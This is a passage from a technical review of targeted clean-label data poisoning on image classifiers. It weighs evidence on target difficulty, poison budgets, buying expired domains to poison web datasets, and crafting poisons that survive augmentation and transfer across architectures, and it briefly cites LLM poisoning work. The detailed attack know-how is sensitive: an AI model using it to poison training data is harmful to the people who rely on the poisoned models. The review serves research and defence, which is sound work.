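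They also compared the nine wrong labels for each picture in pairs, 36,000 in all, and found that a larger gap in $\delta$ went with a larger gap in success. But their plot averages $\delta$ over all pairs with the same gap in success, which can make a weak relation look strong.

These measures are attractive mainly because they are quick to compute. On a ResNet-18, computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels takes 1.3 seconds per picture, and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds. Training a victim model from scratch to test one attack took up to an hour and 40 minutes.

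Calculating exactly how hard a given image is to target is probably impractical. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty as the fewest training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier that fits the changed data gives the target the wanted label. They proved that deciding whether this number falls below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and they compute upper and lower bounds instead. Their attacker changes labels, which a clean-label attacker cannot do, but they too found targets that needed very few changes. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough for a linear classifier to label it a 4.

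### How much of the success is ordinary error?

Some easy targets are pictures that the model gets wrong even without poisoning, so an attack on one may seem to succeed without doing anything. Clean models got only 82.66% of test cats right, for instance, so they mislabel about 170 of the 1,000, and the 50 cats with the lowest EPA must come largely from that group. For 1,976 of all 10,000 test pictures, the label that clean models gave most often during training was wrong.

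Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 combinations of picture and wrong label, which also suggests a large overlap. There were only 1,000 pictures, and a model gives each picture one label, so they must have checked against several clean models that made different mistakes. If nearly all the removed combinations belonged to the 500 low-EPA pictures, about a quarter of the easy group's combinations would have counted as successes without any poisoning.

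Ordinary error still can't explain the main result. When the attacker tries all nine wrong labels on a picture, a model's own mistake can match at most one of them, so ordinary error could produce a success rate of at most 11%. The rate for low-EPA airplanes was 93.83%. Xu and colleagues show one car that clean models recognised in fewer than 3% of checks. The attack succeeded on it 98.61% of the time, which works out as 71 of 72 runs. The poisons determined which wrong label the car got, but the attack mostly replaced one error with another.

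The budget experiments are more vulnerable to this problem. Their success rates are all multiples of 1/80, which fits ten pictures, each tested on eight victim models with a single wrong label. If clean models already favoured that label, their ordinary errors could explain much of the 66% to 70% success rate at a budget of 0.1%. Those errors could not explain the rise to 95% or more at 0.25%, because they don't depend on the number of poisons.

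Two other experiments deal with the objection directly, by using only targets that the clean model gets right.

In the first, the victim fine-tuned with frozen features, and all the clean models labelled every target correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones, and bullseye polytope on 49.8% and 94.7%. Feature collision seems to work mainly on targets that clean models already classify with less confidence. Before the attack, clean models gave the attacker's label an average probability of 14% on the targets where feature collision later succeeded, and about 1% where it failed.

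In the second comparison, victims trained their models from scratch and the attacker wanted airplanes labelled "bird". Xu and colleagues compared pictures with an average EPA of 0.996 with pictures that averaged 0.925, choosing the second group only from pictures that the finished clean model classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of the first group and 90.5% of the second, although the finished model was, if anything, slightly more confident about the second group. This is the best evidence that a picture's training history carries information that the finished model's output does not.

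### Where the prediction is weak

The comparisons above mostly contrast images with very high and very low EPA and leave out those in between. When Xu and colleagues drew 200 airplane images at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample that size. EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation. They describe both as consistent negative correlations, but the first is much weaker.

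Their second score, the dominant prediction score, did a little worse, with correlations of −0.095 and −0.390. It counts how often clean models give an image the label they predict most often for it, correct or not, so it can be used on images whose true label is unknown.

The relation between EPA and success is weak for gradient matching partly because of the budget. At 1%, most attacks on airplanes always succeed, so most pictures share the same score. A fairer test of EPA would use 0.1%, where the hard and easy dogs separate. The relation also doesn't look linear. On a VGG-13 network, for one of the two poison classes tested, gradient matching succeeded on 9% of runs against high-EPA pictures, 97% against middling ones and 100% against low ones. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 0%, 3% and 69%. So gradient matching fails mainly on pictures that clean models almost never get wrong, while bullseye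 polytope works mainly on those they often get wrong. A random sample contains few pictures of either kind.

On TinyImageNet the prediction failed, and low-EPA pictures were the hardest for gradient matching. Its success rates on them were 25% and 53% for two poison classes, against 66% and 78% on high-EPA pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since 500 pictures per class leave the models' predictions noisy throughout training. That is plausible, but judging by the success rates, each group seems to have had only four pictures, so the reversal might not hold up either. The result still counts against EPA as a measure meant to help defenders, because data sets with many classes and few pictures in each are common.

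The evidence therefore shows that success varies enormously from one target to the next, but it only partly supports using EPA to predict that success. EPA identifies the easiest and hardest targets on CIFAR-10, but it does little to predict how well gradient matching will work on a typical image.

The perturbation bound also matters, and Xu and colleagues don't seem to state it. Their success rates suggest a bound of 16, at which Geiping and colleagues reached 90%, rather than the benchmark's 8, at which gradient matching reached 45%. Even for airplanes, which were among the hardest targets for Xu and colleagues, the attack's success rate averaged 79%. If the bound was 16, their hard targets would probably be even harder under the benchmark's rules, and some of the easy ones might no longer be easy.

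### Earlier signs of the same effect

Attackers knew from the start that some targets are easier. Shafahi and colleagues suggested choosing an outlier, an image far from most of the training data, because the decision boundary can move there without changing the classification of many other images. Images close to the boundary should also be easier, since the boundary has to move less. Consistent with this, their attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly with the least confidence, against 53% of random airplanes. But if they tested 30 random airplanes, as in their other trials, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence at best.

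Xu and colleagues say that final confidence does not predict difficulty. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two tests cover different ranges of confidence. Shafahi and colleagues looked for pictures classified with the lowest confidence they could find, while Xu and colleagues compared pictures that were nearly all classified with confidence above 98%. Low confidence may well mark a picture as easier to attack, even if differences in confidence among high-confidence pictures do not predict difficulty.

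Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack the first 20 airplane images in the test set. Success varied widely from one airplane to the next, and they concluded that it depended more on the specific image than on the pair of classes.

MetaPoison was also tested on every pair of classes, with only a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data and a 10% poison budget to reduce computation. The attack could succeed on every pair. Trucks were the hardest images to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. Trucks also made the weakest poisons.

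The classes rank differently under other attacks. In the bullseye attack of Aghakhani and colleagues, trucks made the strongest poisons. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, airplanes and birds were harder targets than trucks, which were not especially hard. The pair of classes matters, but which pairs are easy seems to depend on the attack and on how the victim trains, so a defender could not rely on a single list of vulnerable classes.

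The benchmark results suggest that the choice of class pair has a smaller effect than the benchmark's makers say. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates change dramatically when the pair is random. In their results, feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair, frogs and airplanes, and 92% on random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded in 83% on its original pair, ships and frogs, and 88% on random pairs. The first difference is about two and a half standard errors and the second is about one. Both attacks did worse on their original pairs, so their inventors had not picked unusually easy ones.

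Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of the two effects. The best poison class beat the worst by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the target class, which slightly overstates the effect because they picked the best and worst after seeing the results. The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA airplane pictures was 47 points.

### Should a test report the hardest targets or the easiest?

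Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators rank the test set by EPA and report success on the hardest few percent of images. They call this a worst-case evaluation, but it is the worst case for the attacker, whereas in security the term normally means the worst case for the defender. An attacker who can choose the target will pick an easy one, as Shafahi and colleagues advised.

Which success rate matters depends on how freely the attacker can choose the target. Someone who needs one particular bag to pass a luggage scanner can't switch to an easier one. The average over random targets is a fair estimate of that person's odds before any work begins, and Xu and colleagues are too harsh when they call it misleading. Someone who would be content with any of a hundred bags, or who can choose which photograph of a face to exploit, should be judged by the easiest targets. The success rate on the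 hardest targets shows whether an attack can hit any picture the attacker names. A rate of 47% on the hardest airplanes, at what was probably a generous perturbation bound, shows that it often can't, although the papers that introduced these attacks often write as if it could.

A better report would give the whole spread of success rates across targets, as Xu and colleagues do in their histogram of 900 attacks. Two attacks can both average 45% if one has a 45% chance on every target and the other always works on 45% of targets and never on the rest. The second is more dangerous because the attacker can train a few models on the poisoned data, find out which kind of target this is, and release the poisons only if they work. The benchmark trains one victim of each architecture per target, so its 45% for gradient matching is consistent with either. The histogram suggests that the truth is closer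 to the second.

The same rankings would help attackers choose targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but think the added risk is small, since an attacker could already find easy targets by running many attacks. They expect defenders to gain more, because a defender can give extra protection to the pictures with the lowest EPA. That works only for pictures the defender already has, and the defender usually has no picture of the attacker's bag, while the attacker has one from the beginning.

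## Whether the percentage of poisoned data measures the attacker's cost

Attack papers usually state the poison budget as a percentage, such as 1% of CIFAR-10 or 0.1% of ImageNet, and a small percentage makes an attack seem to take little effort. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the percentage "is not a useful metric for comparisons", because an attack's success can change greatly with the size of the training set even when the percentage stays the same.

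Theory gives the percentage some support. In Koh and Liang's influence formula, the effect of each altered picture is divided by $N$, the number of training pictures. If the attacker alters $P$ pictures, and $\bar I$ is their average effect before that division, then

$$\text{change in the target's loss}\approx\frac{P}{N}\,\bar I .$$

$P/N$ is the poisoned share that attack papers report. By this estimate, 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures should have the same effect as 5 among 500, provided $\bar I$ does not change as the dataset grows, though Koh and Liang expected it to shrink.

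### One percent at every size

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training data at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. They did this first in a reconstruction of each attack's original set-up, then with both attacks in the benchmark's white-box fine-tuning test.

| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision, original set-up | Convex polytope, original set-up | Feature collision, benchmark | Convex polytope, benchmark |
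|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 2% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47% | 100% | 14% | 29% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% | 22% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% | 23% | 19% |
| 25,000 | 250 | not run | not run | 14% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

In the original set-ups, convex polytope's success rate fell as the training set grew, while the other attack's rose. They were tied at 76% with 20,000 images, so convex polytope would have looked much the better attack in a paper that tested only small training sets, and much the worse in one that used all of CIFAR-10. The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. Convex polytope scored 100% with 5 poisons among 500 images, but the rebuilt original test gave 88% under nominally the same conditions, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

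The benchmark columns support the objection more clearly for convex polytope than for feature collision. From 1,000 images upward, feature collision succeeded between 10% and 23% of the time with no trend, about the scatter expected from 100 trials per size if the true rate were a constant 17%. The percentage of poisoned data was therefore a fair measure for that attack in that test. Convex polytope's success fell from 33% to 4%, so the percentage was a poor measure for that attack and for comparing the two.

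Neither sweep included gradient matching or MetaPoison. In the original set-ups, only one attack, a backdoor attack, had victims that trained from scratch. Its success rate rose from 6% with 5 poisons to 92% with 500.

### More poisons, same data

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the training set at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons.

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision, white-box | Feature collision, black-box | Convex polytope, white-box | Convex polytope, black-box |
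|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (2%) | 23% | 7% | 24% | 8% |
| 100 (4%) | 59% | 5% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 250 (10%) | 93% | 17% | 49% | 5% |

They write that the increases from a larger budget "are almost always small". That is true when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network and crafts the poisons on a single surrogate. When the attacker had the victim's network, the larger budget quadrupled feature collision's success rate. Black-box success also rose sharply, from 19.5% with 50 poisons to 69% with 250, when the attacker crafted feature-collision poisons on several architectures at once. The difficulty of reaching a given success rate therefore depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort as well as on the budget.

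The two benchmark sweeps used the same test, so comparing them shows the effect of giving the victim more clean data while the number of poisons stays fixed.

| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

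With 250 poisons, making the training set ten times larger cut feature collision's success rate from 93% to 14%. So the number of poisons alone would be no better a measure of the attacker's effort than the percentage alone, at least when the victim trains only a final layer.

One plausible reason is a limit that Shafahi and colleagues pointed out, that a final layer with too few weights for the number of training pictures may misclassify a poison. In the benchmark's test on a frozen ResNet-18, which describes each picture with 512 numbers, the final layer fitted 99.98% of 2,500 clean training pictures. With 25,000 it probably has to get some wrong, and the poisons are likely candidates because they sit among pictures of another class.

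Larger models may behave differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study of language models, reports that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, with similar results at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Varying the amount of clean data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, also had little effect. Teaching a language model a new behaviour is a different task from making a classifier mislabel one photograph, so the result is only a reason to run the same experiment on image classifiers.

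There is a similar hint for classifiers trained from scratch. With a bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and in 80% with about 640 in ImageNet. The poisons made up 1% and 0.05% of the training data, a 20-fold difference, although the counts are close. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure comes from ten cases and each ImageNet picture gives the attacker about 150,000 pixel values to adjust, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The ImageNet poisons also made up a much larger part of their class.

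### The share of the poison class

Poisons normally all come from one class, so the attacker's share of that class is often far larger than the quoted percentage. The table gives this share, calculated from the class sizes. The ImageNet figures are approximate because its classes vary in size.

| Experiment | Poisons | Share of the training set | Images in the poison class | Share of the poison class |
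|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 25 | 1% | 250 | 10% |
| Largest budget in the fine-tuning sweep | 250 | 10% | 250 | 100% |
| Benchmark, CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 | 1% | 5,000 | 10% |
| Benchmark, TinyImageNet from scratch | 250 | 0.25% | 500 | 50% |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet, smaller budget | about 640 | 0.05% | about 1,280 | about 50% |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet, larger budget | about 1,280 | 0.1% | about 1,280 | nearly 100% |

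By this calculation, feature collision's 93% came from a test in which the victim had no clean images of the poison class. The benchmark's TinyImageNet budget is a quarter of its CIFAR-10 budget as a percentage of the training set, but five times as large as a percentage of the poison class.

Geiping and colleagues poison only 0.1% of ImageNet, but they draw every poison from one class, so in their otter example the attacker must have altered nearly every Labrador retriever image in the data set. The same holds for their test on Google's service. To do this, an attacker would in effect have to be the victim's only source of Labrador images.

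The class share is not a complete measure either, since it stayed at 10% throughout the 1% sweeps while convex polytope's success fell from 100% to 26%. But it reflects what the attacker must gain access to better than the percentage of all data does, because it takes the number of classes into account. A luggage scanner with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", might have half its pictures in the poison class, and an attacker could then poison 1% of the data by controlling 2% of that class. In ImageNet, no single class contains 1% of the data, so an attacker couldn't poison that much from one class.

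### Replacing images or adding them

The budget also depends on whether poisoned images replace clean ones, as in most targeted attacks, or are added to them. Han and colleagues still defined the attack as replacement in 2026. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who adds images to the victim's clean set, but in their experiments they alter the first images of the poison class and leave the rest of CIFAR-10 unchanged.

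Xu and colleagues replace clean pictures with poisoned ones, rather than adding poisoned ones, because earlier work on targeted attacks does so. They suggest that replacing could suit targeted attacks because it keeps the classes balanced. It also makes the poisoned share slightly higher, since the total does not grow. Replacing 500 of 50,000 pictures gives a share of 1%, while adding 500 gives 500/50,500, or 0.99%.

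Over the whole training set that difference is trivial, but within the poison class it can be large. If the class has $n$ pictures and the attacker uses $m$ poisons, the number of poisons per clean picture is

$$\frac{m}{n-m}\ \text{when replacing},\qquad \frac{m}{n}\ \text{when adding}.$$

With 500 poisons in a CIFAR-10 class, the ratio of poisons to clean pictures is 0.11 if the poisons replace clean pictures and 0.10 if they are added. With 250 poisons in a TinyImageNet class, the ratio is 1 if they replace clean pictures and 0.5 if they are added. If the poisons equal 0.1% of ImageNet and are all in one class, replacing leaves almost no clean pictures in that class, while adding leaves all of them, with about one poison for each.

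Lu and colleagues compared adding poisons to the data with replacing clean pictures with poisons. They tested attacks on overall accuracy with a 3% budget on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adding poisons lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 22.97 points, and replacing clean pictures lowered it by 23.10. For a small convolutional network, the drops were 9.55 and 9.62 points. These differences are tiny, but Lu and colleagues removed clean pictures at random from the whole data set, so the results are weak evidence about an attack that removes half of one class. Nobody in this literature seems to have run a targeted attack both ways at such a budget. Lu and colleagues note that an attacker who removed the most important pictures would do more damage, but would probably need direct access to the victim's systems.

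### How many images an outsider can place

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to estimate a realistic budget by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counting how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 9 results for nine of the classes, and 14 for "dog". The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36 results.

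They conclude from this that 25 poisons among 250 pictures of a class is already a large budget. The count supports this conclusion, since the largest source supplied 8.3% of the results on average. But it describes websites as they happened to be. An attacker could post under many names on many sites, and a victim who needs 5,000 pictures of dogs would go far beyond the first 100 results.

An attacker who controls a fraction $s$ of one of $c$ equal classes controls $s/c$ of the whole dataset. With 1,000 classes and a tenth of one class, that is 0.01%, or about 128 ImageNet pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this was far below the budgets in the literature, and gradient matching's ImageNet budgets were five to ten times higher. The gap has since closed, as the generated poisons of Souri and colleagues often worked on ImageNet with 50 to 100 images.

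Outsiders can also get more images into some data sets than a search count suggests. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied large collections distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. Some of the domains have expired by then, and whoever buys one can choose the pictures that later users receive. For $60 a year, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of each collection, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M.

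Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and monitored the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, domains costing under $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images. Older collections have more dead links, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 face pictures labelled by person. That is about 600 pictures, but presumably of many different people, and an attacker who wants to be mistaken for one celebrity needs pictures listed under that celebrity's name.

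In practice, this attack is closer to adding data than to replacing it. It resembles the replacing attack of the laboratory tests because the attacker swaps the picture behind an existing entry and cannot change the caption or add entries. But the domain had expired, so without the attacker the download would have failed and the victim would have had no picture for that entry.

Carlini and colleagues also tested what such access could achieve. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained one model that matches pictures with text. The attack changed the model's label for the chosen picture in 60% of cases, which may mean six successes out of ten, since they chose ten classes for the test. The test is also weak evidence about clean-label attacks, because poisons in data that nobody inspects don't have to look correctly labelled. The result is still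 important for access, because buying a few web addresses can give an attacker control of tens of thousands of images, far more than the attacks on image classifiers use.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. After they warned the maintainers, six of the collections began checking that downloaded files match the originals. The weakness never affected victims who download a fixed archive or photograph luggage in-house.

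Some attackers can realistically control nearly a whole class because its pictures are of them. Huang and colleagues consider a person who submits altered photographs of themselves to a face-identification system so that it later fails to recognise them. They simulated this in CIFAR-10 by altering pictures from the target's own class, with a budget of 10% of the training set, which is the whole class. The victim models misclassified the target in 100% of runs when it was a bird and 95% when it was an airplane. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than the usual one.

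### Spreading the poisons over many classes

An attacker who cannot get enough images of one class could poison several classes, as in MetaPoison's test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. That test used 5,000 poisons and succeeded in 40% to 50% of cases, whereas 500 poisons from a single class had succeeded in 40% to 90%. Spreading the poisons across classes therefore took ten times as many images to reach the lower end of the single-class range.

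The method is meant for data with many classes, but the test altered 10% of every class. In ImageNet, that would be about 128,000 pictures across all 1,000 classes, which would be much harder to place than half of the Labrador pictures. A more useful test would keep the total at 500 altered pictures, with 50 from each class.

Huang and colleagues recommend that defenders let no single source supply a large part of the training set, or even of one class. The per-class limit is needed because a limit on the whole set alone would not stop an attacker who needs only 0.05% of ImageNet.

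### What a paper should report

Readers can compare poisoning budgets only if each paper reports the number of poisons, the number of training pictures, the size of the poison class, and whether the poisons replaced clean pictures or were added to them. Papers should also report the perturbation bound and the attacker's knowledge of the network, because each can change the number of poisons needed. If the attacker crafted more poisons than the victim trained on, as in MetaPoison and the generated-picture attack, the budget should include both numbers.

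The attacker also needs computing time. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by Lu and colleagues, points out that a fixed percentage of a small training set is only a few poisons. A method that makes poisons one at a time can look fast on that set and still be impractical on the full data. Their solution is to test on the complete training set as well.

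Two short sweeps would show how an attack scales, which a single figure cannot. The first would add poisons while the amount of clean data stays fixed, and the second would add clean data while the number of poisons stays fixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the first, and a version of the second in which the number of poisons also grew. For attacks on models trained from scratch, the second sweep matters more, since it would show whether the 500 poisons that work on CIFAR-10 would still work on a web collection a thousand times larger.

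## Whether attacks survive augmentation, unknown models and a different photograph

The number of poisons an attacker needs also depends on how closely the victim's training matches what the attacker prepared for. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested existing recipes under new conditions, so their results don't show whether realistic conditions defeat the attack itself or only poisons that weren't designed for them. Later researchers designed poisons for three of these conditions: random augmentation, an unknown model, and a new photograph of the target.

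### Random crops and flips

Gradient matching is easy to disrupt when the poisons are crafted without augmentation. Geiping and colleagues tested such poisons with a budget of 1% of CIFAR-10 and a perturbation bound of 16. The attack succeeded in every trial when the victim didn't augment either, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim added random crops and flips.

The attacker tunes the pixels of each dog so that the gradient on that exact picture points in the direction the attack needs, but the victim rarely trains on that exact picture. The usual CIFAR-10 augmentation adds four blank pixels on each side, cuts out a window of the original size at random, and mirrors half of the results. There are 81 window positions and two orientations, so the unaltered picture comes up about once in 162 draws. A victim who trains for 40 passes has roughly a 22% chance of ever using a given poison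 unaltered. In the shifted copies, the attacker's small pixel changes land in other positions, where they probably produce a somewhat different gradient.

This is why the full version of gradient matching also crops and flips the poisons during crafting. Their combined gradient becomes

$$G_\Delta(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(a_i(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i;\,w\big),$$

where $a_i$ is a random shift, crop and possible flip that the attacker draws afresh for each poison at each step. The altered copy's pixels are weighted averages of neighbouring pixels in the poison. The attacker can therefore work out how each original pixel affected the gradient and correct it. After many draws, the changes that survive are those that help across most versions of the picture. Success against the augmenting victim rose to 91.25%, which recovers 87% of what augmentation had taken away, at almost no extra computing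 cost.

The same experiment included poisons crafted on eight surrogates without augmentation, which succeeded 78.75% of the time. The paper marks the victim as not augmenting, but this is probably an error. If it were correct, eight surrogates would have done worse than one against a victim that did not augment, and the result would have no bearing on augmentation. Geiping and colleagues also present augmented crafting as a replacement for the eight-model ensemble that needs less computation, which makes sense only if the victim did augment. In that case, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%. Augmented crafting reached 91.25%, but the difference is about one standard error, so its clearer advantage is that it needs less computation.

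MetaPoison fits that reading, because it uses many surrogates and loses little to augmentation. Huang and colleagues crafted 500 poisoned dog images without augmentation and trained 30 victims for each of ten target birds. They call the robustness to augmentation surprising. It may arise because poisons made on 24 networks at different stages of training can't depend on the details of one. The colour shift that MetaPoison applies across a picture may also help, since a crop or a flip moves pixels without changing their colours.

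Preparing for augmentation can also make an attack less successful. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary gradient matching in all four combinations of attacker and victim with and without augmentation. The targets were cars photographed from angles the attacker had not seen, so the success rates are not directly comparable with those above.

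| | Victim augments | Victim does not augment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker crafts through augmentation | 82.4% | 12.1% |
| Attacker crafts without it | 38.8% | 39.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings should leave augmentation out, because the results are then decent whether or not the victim augments. By their figures, this is the better choice only if the chance that the victim augments is below about 38%, and most victims augment.

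Victims also use augmentations other than crops and flips. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, trained victims on gradient-matching poisons at the same budget and bound. The attack succeeded 73.1% of the time with ordinary training, 82.4% with Cut-Out, which blanks a square in each picture, and 58.4% with Mix-Up, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Some defenders use strong augmentation because it can lower the success rate, as Mix-Up did here.

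With a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, an attacker who prepares for ordinary crops and flips recovers nearly all the success lost to them. At a bound of 8, gradient matching's 45% success rate on the benchmark already includes this preparation.

### The same architecture with different weights

For attacks on frozen features, the victim's weights matter far more than its architecture. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's published bullseye poisons, all crafted on a single surrogate ResNet-18, on more networks. The poisons succeeded in 85% of trials on the network that produced them, but in only 10% on a second ResNet-18 with other weights. That was barely higher than the 6% to 9% on ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

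He and colleagues designed their attack for the random variation in training from scratch. Where ordinary gradient matching tries to lower the attacker's loss $A$ at the surrogate's weights $w$, theirs tries to lower it at the worst point nearby:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}A(w+v),\qquad\text{approximately at}\qquad v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla A(w)}{\lVert\nabla A(w)\rVert}.$$

The attacker takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss $A$ fastest, computes the mislabelled target's gradient at the new weights, and matches the poisons to that gradient. (The paper's general formula multiplies by the gradient's length, but it should divide so that the step has length $\rho$.) In the earlier example with two weights, the mislabelled parrot's gradient was $(3,4)$. With He and colleagues' setting of $\rho=0.05$, the step is $(0.03,0.04)$, which raises $A$ by about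 $0.05\times5=0.25$. The attacker is now aiming at a network that scores the parrot a little lower for "dog". The extra step adds almost no computing time.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 victims that trained from scratch for 160 passes.

| Perturbation bound | Poison budget | MetaPoison | Gradient matching | Gradient matching at the worst nearby point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 42.5% | 72.9% | 80.1% |
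| 16 | 0.2% | 30.7% | 63.4% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 1% | 28.1% | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 5.2% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

The new version did better in all six settings, but only the gain at a bound of 8 and a budget of 1% exceeds two standard errors. At a bound of 16, gradient matching lost about 10 points when the number of poisons was cut from 500 to 100, but more than 37 when the bound was halved to 8 and all 500 poisons were kept.

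The reason the method works is not obvious. A network trained from another random start ends up much further from the surrogate than a step of 0.05. He and colleagues argue that the point reached by that step probably still fits the training data, so it can stand in for other networks the victim might end up with. That argument is loose, and the evidence for the method is its measured gains.

The older remedy is to craft the poisons on more surrogate models. With the worst-point method, one surrogate gave 80.0% success in 157 seconds of computing, and eight gave 87.1% in 1,563 seconds. He and colleagues count this against ensembles, since it takes ten times the computing time to gain seven points. But an attacker with one target and one chance would probably accept a 26-minute run.

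Longer training also seems to weaken the poisons. He and colleagues found lower success after 160 passes than after 40, which they say is why gradient matching scored 73% in their tests and 90% in the original paper. Chen and colleagues say that training settings make no difference as long as the surrogate has converged. They base this on a single ImageNet run in which the victim trained for twice as many passes as the surrogate, so He and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, at least for CIFAR-10.

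### A network of a different type

Gradient matching fails most clearly across architectures on the benchmark's VGG11 victim (bound 8, budget 1%). The table compares those scores with those of the attack by Chen and colleagues, which matches the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction.

| Attack and surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
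| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Gradient matching, two of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |
| Direction and length, one ResNet-18 | 52% | 42% | 20% | 38.00% |
| Direction and length, four ResNet-18s | 61% | 57% | 19% | 45.67% |

The attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 but 8% of the time on VGG11. Adding more surrogates of the same type did not improve the VGG11 result, while using a mixture of types raised it to 35%.

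Geiping and colleagues conclude that the poisons "generalize across architectures", but every victim in that test belonged to a type in the mixture. The 40.67% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has a shortlist of three architectures and knows that the right one is on it. Crafting on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 alone and attacking VGG11 would have tested an architecture outside the mixture. The nearest evidence on the benchmark is the rows whose surrogates are all ResNet-18s. There, gradient matching succeeded against VGG11 only 7% to 8% of the time. Matching the gradients' length as well raised this to about 20%, a real gain of around two and a half standard errors, but most attacks still failed.

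A better-chosen surrogate may help more than a better attack. Chen and colleagues crafted poisons on each of four architectures and tested each set on all four. The poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16, and the targets were unseen views of cars. LeViT-384 is partly a vision transformer, a network that uses attention to relate different parts of a picture to one another. The last column, calculated from their figures, averages the results for the three victims whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

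| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT-384 victim | Average over other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 40.8% | 17.2% | 10.1% | 22.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.7% | 81.9% | 30.6% | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| VGG11 | 80.2% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| LeViT-384 | 32.9% | 14.0% | 57.3% | 82.0% | 34.7% |

ResNet-18, the surrogate that most papers use, was the worst choice. Poisons crafted on VGG11 worked on other types of network three times as often, and succeeded in 41% of trials against a Swin V2, a more recent vision transformer. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the benchmark's low scores against unfamiliar networks partly reflect its choice of surrogate. Chen and colleagues note that VGG11 lacks residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that ResNets and MobileNetV2 have, but don't show that this is why its poisons transfer better.

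Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with MetaPoison. Poisons made with VGG13 did much worse on a ResNet20 than poisons made with ResNet20 did on a VGG13. They suspected that VGG13 was a worse surrogate because it had no batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Their ResNet20 poisons succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures. The two papers use different attacks, target pictures and training recipes, so an attacker can't pick the best surrogate from either paper's results. But the attacker can privately train several likely victim models and test which one produces poisons that work best on the others.

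He and colleagues tested poisons made with a ResNet-18 against a vision transformer at a bound of 16. Gradient-matching poisons succeeded on 36.2% of trials, and their own version on 41.5%. The transformer started from pretrained weights rather than being trained from scratch.

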